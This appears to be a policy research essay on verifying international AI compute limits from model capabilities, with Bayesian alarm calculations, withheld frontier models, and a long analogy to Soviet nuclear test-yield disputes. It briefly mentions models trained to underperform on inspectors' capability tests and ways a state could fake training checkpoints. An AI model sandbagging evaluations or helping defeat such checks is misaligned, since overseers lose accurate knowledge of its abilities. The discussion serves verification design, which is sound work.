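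Some people looked for signs of distillation in what K3 can't do. One security tester, quoted by Mowshowitz, found that K3 did worse than Grok 4.5 on most of the tester's own benchmarks, which was odd for a model that codes so well. Fable refuses many cybersecurity tasks, so a model trained to code on Fable's outputs might not have learned those skills. But the same weakness would appear if Moonshot had left such tasks out of K3's training, or if K3 were worse at long chains of reasoning. The person who suggested the distillation explanation thought weaker reasoning was more likely.

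Commentators disagree less about how much distillation contributed to K3's capabilities than the political argument might suggest. Lambert thinks it contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". Mowshowitz says it clearly explains some of K3's capabilities but nowhere near all of them. Dean Ball, a former White House official who now works at OpenAI, doubted that distillation could explain away K3's performance, even though OpenAI has a strong commercial interest in the opposite view.

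I think they are probably right, because the calculation from K2 leaves only a factor of about two to five to be explained by distillation and Moonshot's own reinforcement learning combined. But distillation could still account for a large part of K3's advantage on particular tasks, especially the long coding jobs where Claude was strongest and K3 made the biggest impression.

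## What can be inferred when the strongest models are not released?

Anyone could examine Kimi K3 because Moonshot published it. But a state that has broken a compute limit can keep the resulting model secret and go on publishing ordinary ones. A weak public model, or none at all, therefore does not show that a state has complied.

Suppose that 20 percent of violating runs lead to a model outsiders can test, and that the test catches half of those. The verifier then detects only 10 percent of violations. Suppose also that the test wrongly flags 5 percent of honest states, and that the verifier starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that this state is cheating. If the test raises no alarm, Bayes' rule gives

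P(violation | no alarm) = (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 9.5%

So the verifier is almost as suspicious as before. A more accurate test would hardly help. Even if it detected every violating model that outsiders could test, the probability of a violation would fall only to 8.6 percent, because four out of five violating models stay hidden. Greater visibility would help more, since the original test would bring the probability down to 5.5 percent if every violating run led to a model that outsiders could test.

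Waiting longer doesn't help much either, because a state that hides one violating model will probably hide the next. If 80 percent of violators always hide their models, the probability of a violation stays above 8 percent, even if the verifier eventually catches all the other violators and clears every honest state it wrongly flagged. If chance instead decided each time whether a violating model became visible, ten rounds without an alarm would lower the probability to about 6 percent.

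### Ways to withhold a model

A withheld model is one that its developer uses internally or keeps secret. Some forms of withholding still let outsiders learn a lot. Franzen (2026) reported in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* that Google announced Carbon on October 28, 2026, but at first opened it only to selected cybersecurity defenders. Artificial Analysis had already scored it at 59 points on its index, nine more than Argon, Google's best public model. A verifier could therefore have compared Carbon with other models before the public could use it. But Google gave no parameter count, so nobody could have checked the score against even a rough compute estimate.

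Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview for longer. Its staff began using an early version on February 24, 2026. On April 7, Anthropic published a system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks, and said it would not release the model to the general public, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to organizations that maintain important software, about 50 of them according to DataLearnerAI's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card深度解读* (2026).

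A developer can also release a model while holding back some of its abilities. In June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms, Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and gave Fable safeguards that block high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) adds that when a request triggered these safeguards, Anthropic could pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. A verifier who tested Fable on cybersecurity tasks might therefore have measured Opus's abilities instead of Fable's.

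A developer can also release a smaller model distilled from a larger secret one. When Meta released two Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025, it only previewed their larger teacher, Behemoth, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* suggests that Fable 5 is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, but this is a guess. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to do this routinely, because the largest models cost too much to serve and competitors could distill them. Like any distilled model, the public one may look too capable for its declared compute, so a secret teacher can still raise suspicion indirectly.

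Release can also depend on the country. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by four American companies between 2018 and May 2026 and found that some models reached Europe late or not at all. Sometimes a government causes the delay. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, the US government used export controls to hold back Fable 5 and also restricted GPT-5.6.

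The hardest case is a state program that publishes nothing. No example involving a frontier model is well documented, but that is only weak evidence that none exists, since a successful program would stay undocumented. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety research group Apollo Research, mentions that AI companies might merge with government projects or come under state control. A verifier would then have no scores, weights or customers' reports.

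### How long do models stay hidden?

The known release delays for American companies range from two weeks to ten months. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* gives the two longest, for GPT-4 and o1. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) reports that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, which is consistent with Redwood's figure of about seven months between the end of its main training run and its release. The Gemini dates come from Franzen and from Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026), and the Kimi K3 dates come from *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026).

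| Model | Earlier stage | Later stage | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Main training run finished | Release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | OpenAI had the model but kept it secret | Release, September 2024 | 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use, February 24, 2026 | Partner access, April 7 | 6 weeks |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Partner access, September 30, 2026 | General release, October 13 | 13 days |
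| Gemini 4 Carbon | Partner access, October 28, 2026 | General release, November 10 | 13 days |
| Kimi K3 | Hosted access, July 16, 2026 | Published weights, July 27 | 11 days |

The short delays exclude the time when these models were available only inside their companies. Mythos Preview is more usefully compared with Fable 5, the first generally available Claude model of about the same ability. Fable 5 came out in June, 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff started using Mythos.

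It is unclear whether delays are getting longer. Redwood thinks companies now release most models soon after training and testing them, because competitors would otherwise get ahead. Acharya and Delaney argue in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the best models increasingly stay hidden. Their example is an OpenAI model that performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, months before OpenAI planned to release it. Of the 20 interviewed researchers who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected public release.

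If a country delays releasing its best model, a verifier who judges that model by the best public one could underestimate its training compute, even if nobody has cheated. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a 15-week delay would put the public model about 4 points behind, and a ten-month delay about 12. At Ho and colleagues' average slope, those gaps correspond to 2.7 and 18 times the training compute. The same delays would produce larger capability gaps if progress sped up.

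Delays also distort a verifier's tests of public models, because the verifier uses release dates in place of the dates when training finished. Suppose a leading developer finishes a model in January but releases it in August. A follower finishes an equally good model the next August and releases it at once. The follower seems to have had 12 months of progress in methods to draw on but actually had 19. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, the verifier would expect the follower to need one sixth of the leader's compute, when about one seventeenth would be normal, and would overestimate the follower's compute by a factor of 2.8. The error is smaller if the follower relied on copying or distilling the leader's model, since it couldn't start until the release.

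### Signs of a model nobody has seen

Outsiders who can't test a model may still notice what someone has done with it. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government and would not publish their methods or the exact timing of the discoveries.

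A verifier learns from this that both companies had capable unreleased models, but very little about how they trained them. The statement contains no figures for compute, the number of attempts or the amount of human help. The models could have been much larger than the public ones, or similar in size with better post-training. Two companies made such discoveries separately, so a secret method known to only one of them is a less likely explanation.

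A single result is hard to interpret because a developer can try many times and report only the success. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 95 percent chance of solving the problem within 3,000. An outsider who sees only the solution can't tell whether it came from this model or a far stronger one that succeeds 95 percent of the time on its first try. Repeated attempts work best for proofs and security flaws, because a computer can check whether each attempt succeeded. They are much less useful for a military plan or a business strategy, where nobody can easily pick out the best of 3,000 attempts.

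This kind of search can use far less compute than training a better model. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP to generate a token. If 5,000 copies each generated 50 tokens a second for a week, they would use 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 3 percent of the draft treaty's cap on a training run. None of that would count towards the cap, because the copies aren't being trained. So a surprising proof may come from heavy use of inference compute rather than an undeclared training run.

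To test whether the state could have solved the problem without hidden training, the verifier could give the same problem to the best model the state could lawfully have, with a very large token budget. If that model solves it, the state's solution is weak evidence of hidden training. A failure would be less informative, because the state might have used better software around its model or had experts guide it. The published solution must also be kept out of the model's training data and search tools, since access to it would make the problem easier.

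Repeated successes are better evidence than one. If a state's researchers solved hard problems in many unrelated fields within a few weeks, luck and expert guidance would be less convincing explanations, though the state could still be running a legal model on a very large number of chips.

Outsiders may be able to detect an unreleased model's security discoveries from the software fixes that follow. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. An outsider might have noticed an unusual number of fixes, but a state that wanted to use such flaws for spying would not report them.

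Defensive measures can also reveal a discovery. Three days before the joint statement, the US government called for a faster move to cryptography based on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own switch up from several years away to the first half of 2027. A foreign intelligence service that saw a rival replace its encryption so quickly might suspect the rival had found a weakness. But the rival might just as well have learned of someone else's discovery or be worried about quantum computers.

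Commercial products are easier to test repeatedly, but a company can improve a product's performance with private data, specialist software or unseen human staff. Military use is harder to interpret because outsiders rarely see the failures, and performance also depends on sensors, weapons and operators. Neither gives a useful compute estimate unless the verifier can isolate the model's contribution.

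Accidental disclosure may be the most useful sign. According to DataLearnerAI, which credits Fortune, outsiders first learned about Mythos on March 26, when Anthropic left a draft blog post publicly accessible. That was 30 days after internal use began and 12 days before the announcement. The draft described Mythos as far ahead of every other model in cybersecurity. The leak showed that the model existed, which is hard to establish from the other signs, but it gave outsiders nothing to test.

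### Reasons to hide and reasons to exaggerate

Developers may withhold their strongest models for security or commercial reasons, so withholding is not itself a sign of cheating. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses a mathematical model of attackers and defenders to compare releasing a new AI system publicly with giving it to defenders first. Early access for defenders was better throughout the range of costs it examined. Stix and colleagues describe a more selfish motive. A company that uses its best model to speed up its own research may gain more by keeping it than by selling access to competitors.

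Anthropic used Mythos Preview heavily for coding and generating data while withholding it from the public, so a withheld model can improve later public ones even if nobody outside the developer uses it. An honest state could withhold a model for all these reasons, as well as for ordinary military secrecy, so a verifier who treated every withheld model as suspicious would accuse many honest states.

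States and companies also have reasons to show what they can do. A company needs customers and investors, and a state may want to impress allies or deter an enemy. Some will exaggerate. A state could present a result as the work of its own model when human experts or a foreign model did most of it, or publicize one success without disclosing that it took thousands of attempts. It might even hint at a large secret model that doesn't exist, to improve its position in negotiations.

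Bluffing of this kind could make the test in the opening calculation worthless. If it raised the share of honest states that set off an alarm from 5 to 10 percent, an honest state would be as likely to set off an alarm as a violator. A compute limit should discourage open boasting more than vague hints, because a state that boasted would in effect be accusing itself of a violation.

People can also overestimate a model in good faith. *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* quotes Anthropic's admission that several early internal claims about major research contributions by Mythos Preview "have not held up". If employees with full access can overestimate a model in the first few weeks, a foreign government working from rumors should be very careful about judging its capabilities.

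### Could an agreement require access to internal models?

National laws on internal models rely mostly on what developers choose to report. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the main American and European rules. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover internal use, but they require summaries of risks rather than the underlying test results, and neither provides for independent verification. A proposed US federal law would let regulators demand code, data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to investigate, and the law would be enforceable only once a company released its system externally. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

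Several proposals go further. Stix and colleagues want companies to give selected government agencies a system card before they use an advanced model internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Developers would also state whether an internal model is related to a public one, for example through distillation, and what share of their internal inference runs on internal models. They could send sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside experts instead of publishing them.

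Three of these disclosures would help a verifier of compute limits. Regular scores would remove the delay between training and testing. Information about distillation would reveal a larger teacher behind a small public model. The share of inference would help show whether a result came from a better model or from running a model for longer. But the proposals concern companies that report to regulators in their own country or to auditors they trust. A state would be much more reluctant to let a rival examine a model it uses for intelligence work.

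As a compromise, inspectors could run an agreed set of tests inside the state's own facility and take away only the scores, leaving the weights in the building. Anthropic's work with the evaluation group METR is a limited precedent. Charnock and colleagues describe how METR received internal documents and put written and spoken questions to the company. But Anthropic agreed to that voluntarily, and METR isn't a foreign government. Inspectors would also need some assurance that the state hadn't trained the model to do badly on their tests.

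Access to a model doesn't show how its developer achieved its capabilities. Mythos Preview improved on earlier Claude models by more than expected from the previous trend. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and interviewed the people involved to confirm this. It called these interviews its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the details were sensitive. A state with a real breakthrough would have the same difficulty proving how it made its gains, and inspectors would need its training records as well as its model.

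Required access would mainly help with understated runs, where the state admits that the model exists. A state that had trained a model in secret would leave it off the list, but a duty to list every model above a certain capability would still make such a case easier to prove. The verifier would only have to show that the state had an unlisted model of that kind, not that the model took more compute than the state had declared. A leaked document, an employee's testimony or a copy of the weights might be enough.

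## When does a capability surprise justify an accusation?

When a test suggests that a state has understated its compute, the verifier can accuse the state, ask it questions or do nothing. The right choice depends on how likely a violation is and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### From an alarm to a decision

Suppose a verifier puts the chance that a state has cheated at 5 percent before testing its model. The test raises an alarm for 60 percent of violators and 6 percent of honest states. These are roughly the rates to expect if the alarm goes off at an apparent tenfold excess and violators use about 14 times their declared compute. After an alarm,

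P(violation | alarm) = (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.06) ≈ 34%

In 1,000 such cases, the alarm would catch 30 of the 50 violators and wrongly flag 57 of the 950 honest states. An alarm therefore raises the probability of a violation almost sevenfold, from 5 percent to about 34 percent, but the flagged state is still about twice as likely to be honest as not. A government that initially put the probability at 20 percent would end at 71 percent, and one that started at 1 percent would end at 9 percent, so two governments can agree about the test's accuracy and still disagree about whether to accuse.

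False alarms would also be routine. If a verifier screens 40 honest models a year and the alarm wrongly flags one in 18 (the rate implied by the spread among major developers' models), the verifier should expect about two false alarms a year. People tend to investigate the models that stand out, as they did with DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3. A verifier who picks the year's most surprising model and then applies the one-in-18 rate to it will be far too suspicious, because the most surprising of 40 honest models has a 90 percent chance of setting off the alarm.

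Let p be the probability of a violation, F the harm done by a false accusation and M the harm done by leaving a real violation unchallenged. An accusation does more good than harm on average if

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

If accusing an honest state does as much harm as leaving a violation unchallenged, the verifier should accuse only when the probability of a violation is above 50 percent, so 34 percent is not enough. But if privately questioning an honest state does only a twentieth as much harm as leaving a violation unchallenged, questioning is worthwhile above about 5 percent.

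To raise the probability of a violation from 34 to 90 percent, the verifier would need evidence that is 17 times as likely from a violator as from an honest state. More benchmarks probably won't provide it, because an unusually good training recipe would raise those scores too.

### The dispute over Soviet nuclear tests

The United States faced a similar problem in the 1980s. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty remained unratified until 1990, but both countries said they were observing it. American analysts had no access to the Soviet test sites, so they estimated yields from seismic waves. They measured the magnitude of each explosion and solved this equation for the yield:

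magnitude = A + B × log₁₀(yield) + bias correction

The constants A and B came from American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, explains why they didn't fit Soviet tests. The rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of an explosion's energy, while the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan is cold and solid and transmits it well, so the same bomb produces a larger signal in Kazakhstan. The correction for this bias has the same role as b, the quality of methods and data, in the line relating a model's capability to its compute. If the analyst gets it wrong, an honest party appears to have exceeded the limit.

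The United States already had evidence of the problem from its own tests. In 1965 it set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons (van der Vink and Paine, 1993, *The Politics of Verification*). For the Soviet site, most evidence pointed to a correction of 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. Sykes later estimated the slope B at 0.79 (1991, *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*). At that slope, leaving out a correction of 0.35 multiplies the estimated yield by 10^(0.35 / 0.79), or about 2.8, so a legal 150-kiloton test would be estimated at about 420 kilotons.

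In 1977 the scientific panel advising the Air Force's monitoring center accepted that a correction was necessary. But according to van der Vink and Paine, critics of American policy, it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. With half of a 0.35 correction, a 150-kiloton test would look like one of about 250 kilotons. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

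The Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection* reports that people who believed the Soviets were cheating put the largest tests at 260 to 800 kilotons, while two seismologists put the seven largest at close to 150. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the accusations on a failure to account for geology. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* objected that any correction was "at best an educated guess" and that the Carter administration had adopted one instead of challenging Moscow.

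The Heritage Foundation also had an argument that didn't depend on the correction, because tests at the same site share the same bias and analysts can compare them with each other. The largest explosions at the Kazakh site had grown markedly about two years after the treaty, and the foundation thought this pattern strongly suggested violations. The Office of Technology Assessment gave innocent explanations. The pattern had been similar in the two years before the treaty, and the Soviets might have moved their large tests to Kazakhstan from an Arctic site.

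The most useful check was to apply the same method to American tests. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests appeared to exceed 150 kilotons, depending on the method, and so did about as many American ones. If a country tests right at the limit, random error alone will make about half of those tests appear to exceed it. Similarly, a state that trains right up to a compute cap will appear to exceed it about half the time, even if the verifier's estimates are right on average.

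An inconclusive measurement should leave the probability of a violation roughly where it was, but some officials treated their own uncertainty as evidence of guilt. According to van der Vink and Paine, the director of the US arms control agency testified in 1988 that Soviet violations were likely, on the grounds that the United States couldn't yet verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

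In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The Americans used a method called CORRTEX. They lowered an electrical cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb, and the shock wave crushed the cable as it spread. They calculated the yield from how fast the cable shortened, so they didn't need to know how well the deeper rock carried seismic waves.

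The yields remained classified, but according to a press report that Sykes cites, the American and Soviet teams measured the Soviet explosion at 115 and 122 kilotons. Seismic estimates were very close, at 113 kilotons in Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, and 118 in Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990), *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*. For the American explosion, CORRTEX reportedly gave 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit, while the Soviet seismic estimate was 140. The State Department said the test had complied. Even the on-site method could therefore have led to a false accusation, this time against the United States.

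In February 1990 the American government softened its charge, saying only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. The treaty was ratified that December, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the success of the experiments. The apparent violations shrank as estimates improved. By 1991 Sykes put only five tests from the treaty period above 150 kilotons, the largest at 170, and judged all of them consistent with compliance. He couldn't rule out that the Soviets had exceeded the limit by 10 percent or less.

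### Why AI is harder to calibrate

Estimates of AI training compute from test scores have a much larger error than seismic estimates of nuclear yield. American officials said their seismic estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of results would fall between half and twice the true yield. The Office of Technology Assessment thought calibration could reduce that factor to 1.3. For compute estimates, the spread that Mertens and colleagues measured gives a corresponding factor of about 17.

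Combining methods helped the seismologists because estimates from different kinds of waves have largely independent errors. Three independent methods, each accurate to within a factor of two, are together accurate to within a factor of 1.5. Combining benchmarks doesn't improve compute estimates in the same way, because a good training recipe makes the estimates from all of them too high.

The rock under a nuclear test site stays the same, so one calibration explosion helps analysts interpret both past and future tests there. Training recipes keep changing, so a calibration run soon goes out of date, and analysts can learn little from it about other developers. Nobody could credibly hide a nuclear explosion above 10 kilotons from seismometers, but a state can keep a model secret or train it to do badly on capability tests.

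A training run is in one respect easier to investigate than an explosion, because it takes weeks and produces intermediate copies of the model. If the state keeps those copies, an inspector can use them to repeat parts of the run long afterwards.

### What could follow an alarm

The least intrusive response is to ask the state privately for an explanation. A truthful state could give the number of training tokens, name any teacher models and point out mistakes in the verifier's assumptions. One published figure was enough to correct a large error in an outside estimate for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. The state decides what to reveal, though competitors could learn something about its efficiency even from a token count.

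A state's explanation proves little by itself, since a dishonest state can supply false but consistent numbers. When the Carter administration privately protested about Soviet nuclear tests, Moscow rejected the charge, and the dispute lasted more than a decade. An explanation is still useful because it commits the state to specific claims that inspectors can check later.

The state could also disclose its recipe to a neutral laboratory, which would train small models with and without it. Suppose a model shows a tenfold excess and the laboratory confirms that the recipe cuts the compute needed by a factor of five. The unexplained excess is then only twofold, which nearly a third of honestly declared models would exceed. The state would have shown that its method works, but not how much compute it used. Disclosure would also put at risk perhaps its most valuable commercial secret. A truthful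 state might still fail the laboratory's test if its method's gains appear only in large runs.

Training records can provide more direct evidence about compute. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in their memory. The developer would keep a training transcript, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Inspectors would collect snapshots from a random sample of chips and match them to the transcript. They would then check that training from one checkpoint, with the recorded data and settings, produces the next. The developer would give the inspectors only hashes, short codes that identify files without revealing them, and the two sides would re-run these training segments together in a secure facility.

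If a run has 1,000 segments between checkpoints and the state has faked 5 percent of them, re-running 60 at random has a 95 percent chance of including a fake. Re-running 60 segments of a 10^24 FLOP run, the draft treaty's cap, would take 1,000 H100s less than two days. But if the state hid all its extra training in a single segment, the same sample would have only a 6 percent chance of including it. Inspectors should therefore also re-run the segments in which the weights changed most.

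*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adds two safeguards. The developer commits to a random seed in advance, which makes it harder to pass off already trained weights as a fresh start. Inspectors can also test whether a checkpoint predicts the most recent training data unusually well, because models briefly overfit to the data they were just trained on. These checks caught every attack known from earlier research on such proofs.

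A truthful state with complete training records could come close to clearing itself, because a capability alarm concerns a particular model and the records show how that model was trained. But they wouldn't show whether a secret larger model had written some of the training data, or whether the state had trained other models elsewhere. The records also help only if the state kept them from the start, so an agreement would have to require them before any alarm.

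The main danger for an honest state is that the secure facility leaks its data and weights. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". Baker and colleagues list tests for data and code designed to fool partial re-runs as an unsolved problem.

The most intrusive response is a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a site because another party suspects it. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) suggests that inspecting one small hidden cluster could reveal its links to others. Inspectors could also question staff and audit documents and code, as Wasil and colleagues propose. But a test score doesn't show where a model was trained, so the verifier would need other intelligence to choose a site. A truthful state could show that a particular building had no undeclared chips, but it couldn't prove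 that there were none elsewhere.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on lessons from arms control, points out that the same cluster may serve companies, intelligence agencies and the military, so inspectors could learn how quickly a state can mobilize its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. These numbers reflected how much uncertainty and spying each government would accept, not what seismology required. The talks failed to produce a complete ban.

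A state might refuse any of these requests. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal as a violation in itself, and that verifiers could presume the state is hiding a substantive one, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. A refusal reveals less when cooperating would harm honest states, because more of them would refuse too. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 34 percent chance that a state has committed a violation, and 90 percent of violators would refuse. If 30 percent of honest states would also refuse, a refusal raises that chance to 61 percent. If 80 percent of them would, because the inspection threatens their military secrets, it rises only to 37 percent. Inspections that protect secrets better therefore also make refusals more informative.

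### Should capability evidence have a formal role?

The argument for giving capability tests a formal role is that they are cheap, require no access to the state's facilities and don't depend on its chip records. They can flag a training run that hardware monitoring missed and help prioritize a limited number of inspections. Governments will draw conclusions from surprising models anyway, as the White House did with Kimi K3, and an agreed procedure would at least require both sides to use the same method.

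The strongest objection is that false alarms would fall most often on honest states with better training recipes. A laboratory with a much better recipe might set off the alarm with every model it releases, then have to reveal that recipe to clear itself. Competitors could raise alarms just to learn its secrets. The laboratory might then withhold its best models, leaving the verifier with less evidence. Test scores also come late. Daley argues that detecting a run only after the state has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

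Who judges the evidence could also bias the result. Van der Vink and Paine blame the nuclear dispute partly on the American institutions that assessed whether test limits were verifiable while opposing further limits. The Heritage Foundation suspected the opposite bias in the Carter administration.

These objections are good reasons not to let an alarm lead directly to sanctions or a public charge, but they are much weaker reasons not to let it start a private inquiry. An agreement could set the method and threshold in advance, update them as training methods improve, and require the verifier to run the same test on its own side's models before questioning anyone else's. It could also limit how many inquiries each party may start. The nuclear treaty allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year because nobody could predict a bomb's yield exactly. A compute agreement could likewise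 treat one or two unexplained alarms a year as normal.

An accusation would need evidence that a good recipe couldn't produce, such as a training transcript that fails when inspectors re-run it. Suppose 80 percent of violators would fail this test, and 2 percent of honest states would also fail, perhaps because of damaged files. A failure would then raise the verifier's suspicion from 34 to about 95 percent, enough to justify an accusation even if a false one did ten times as much harm as leaving a violation unchallenged.
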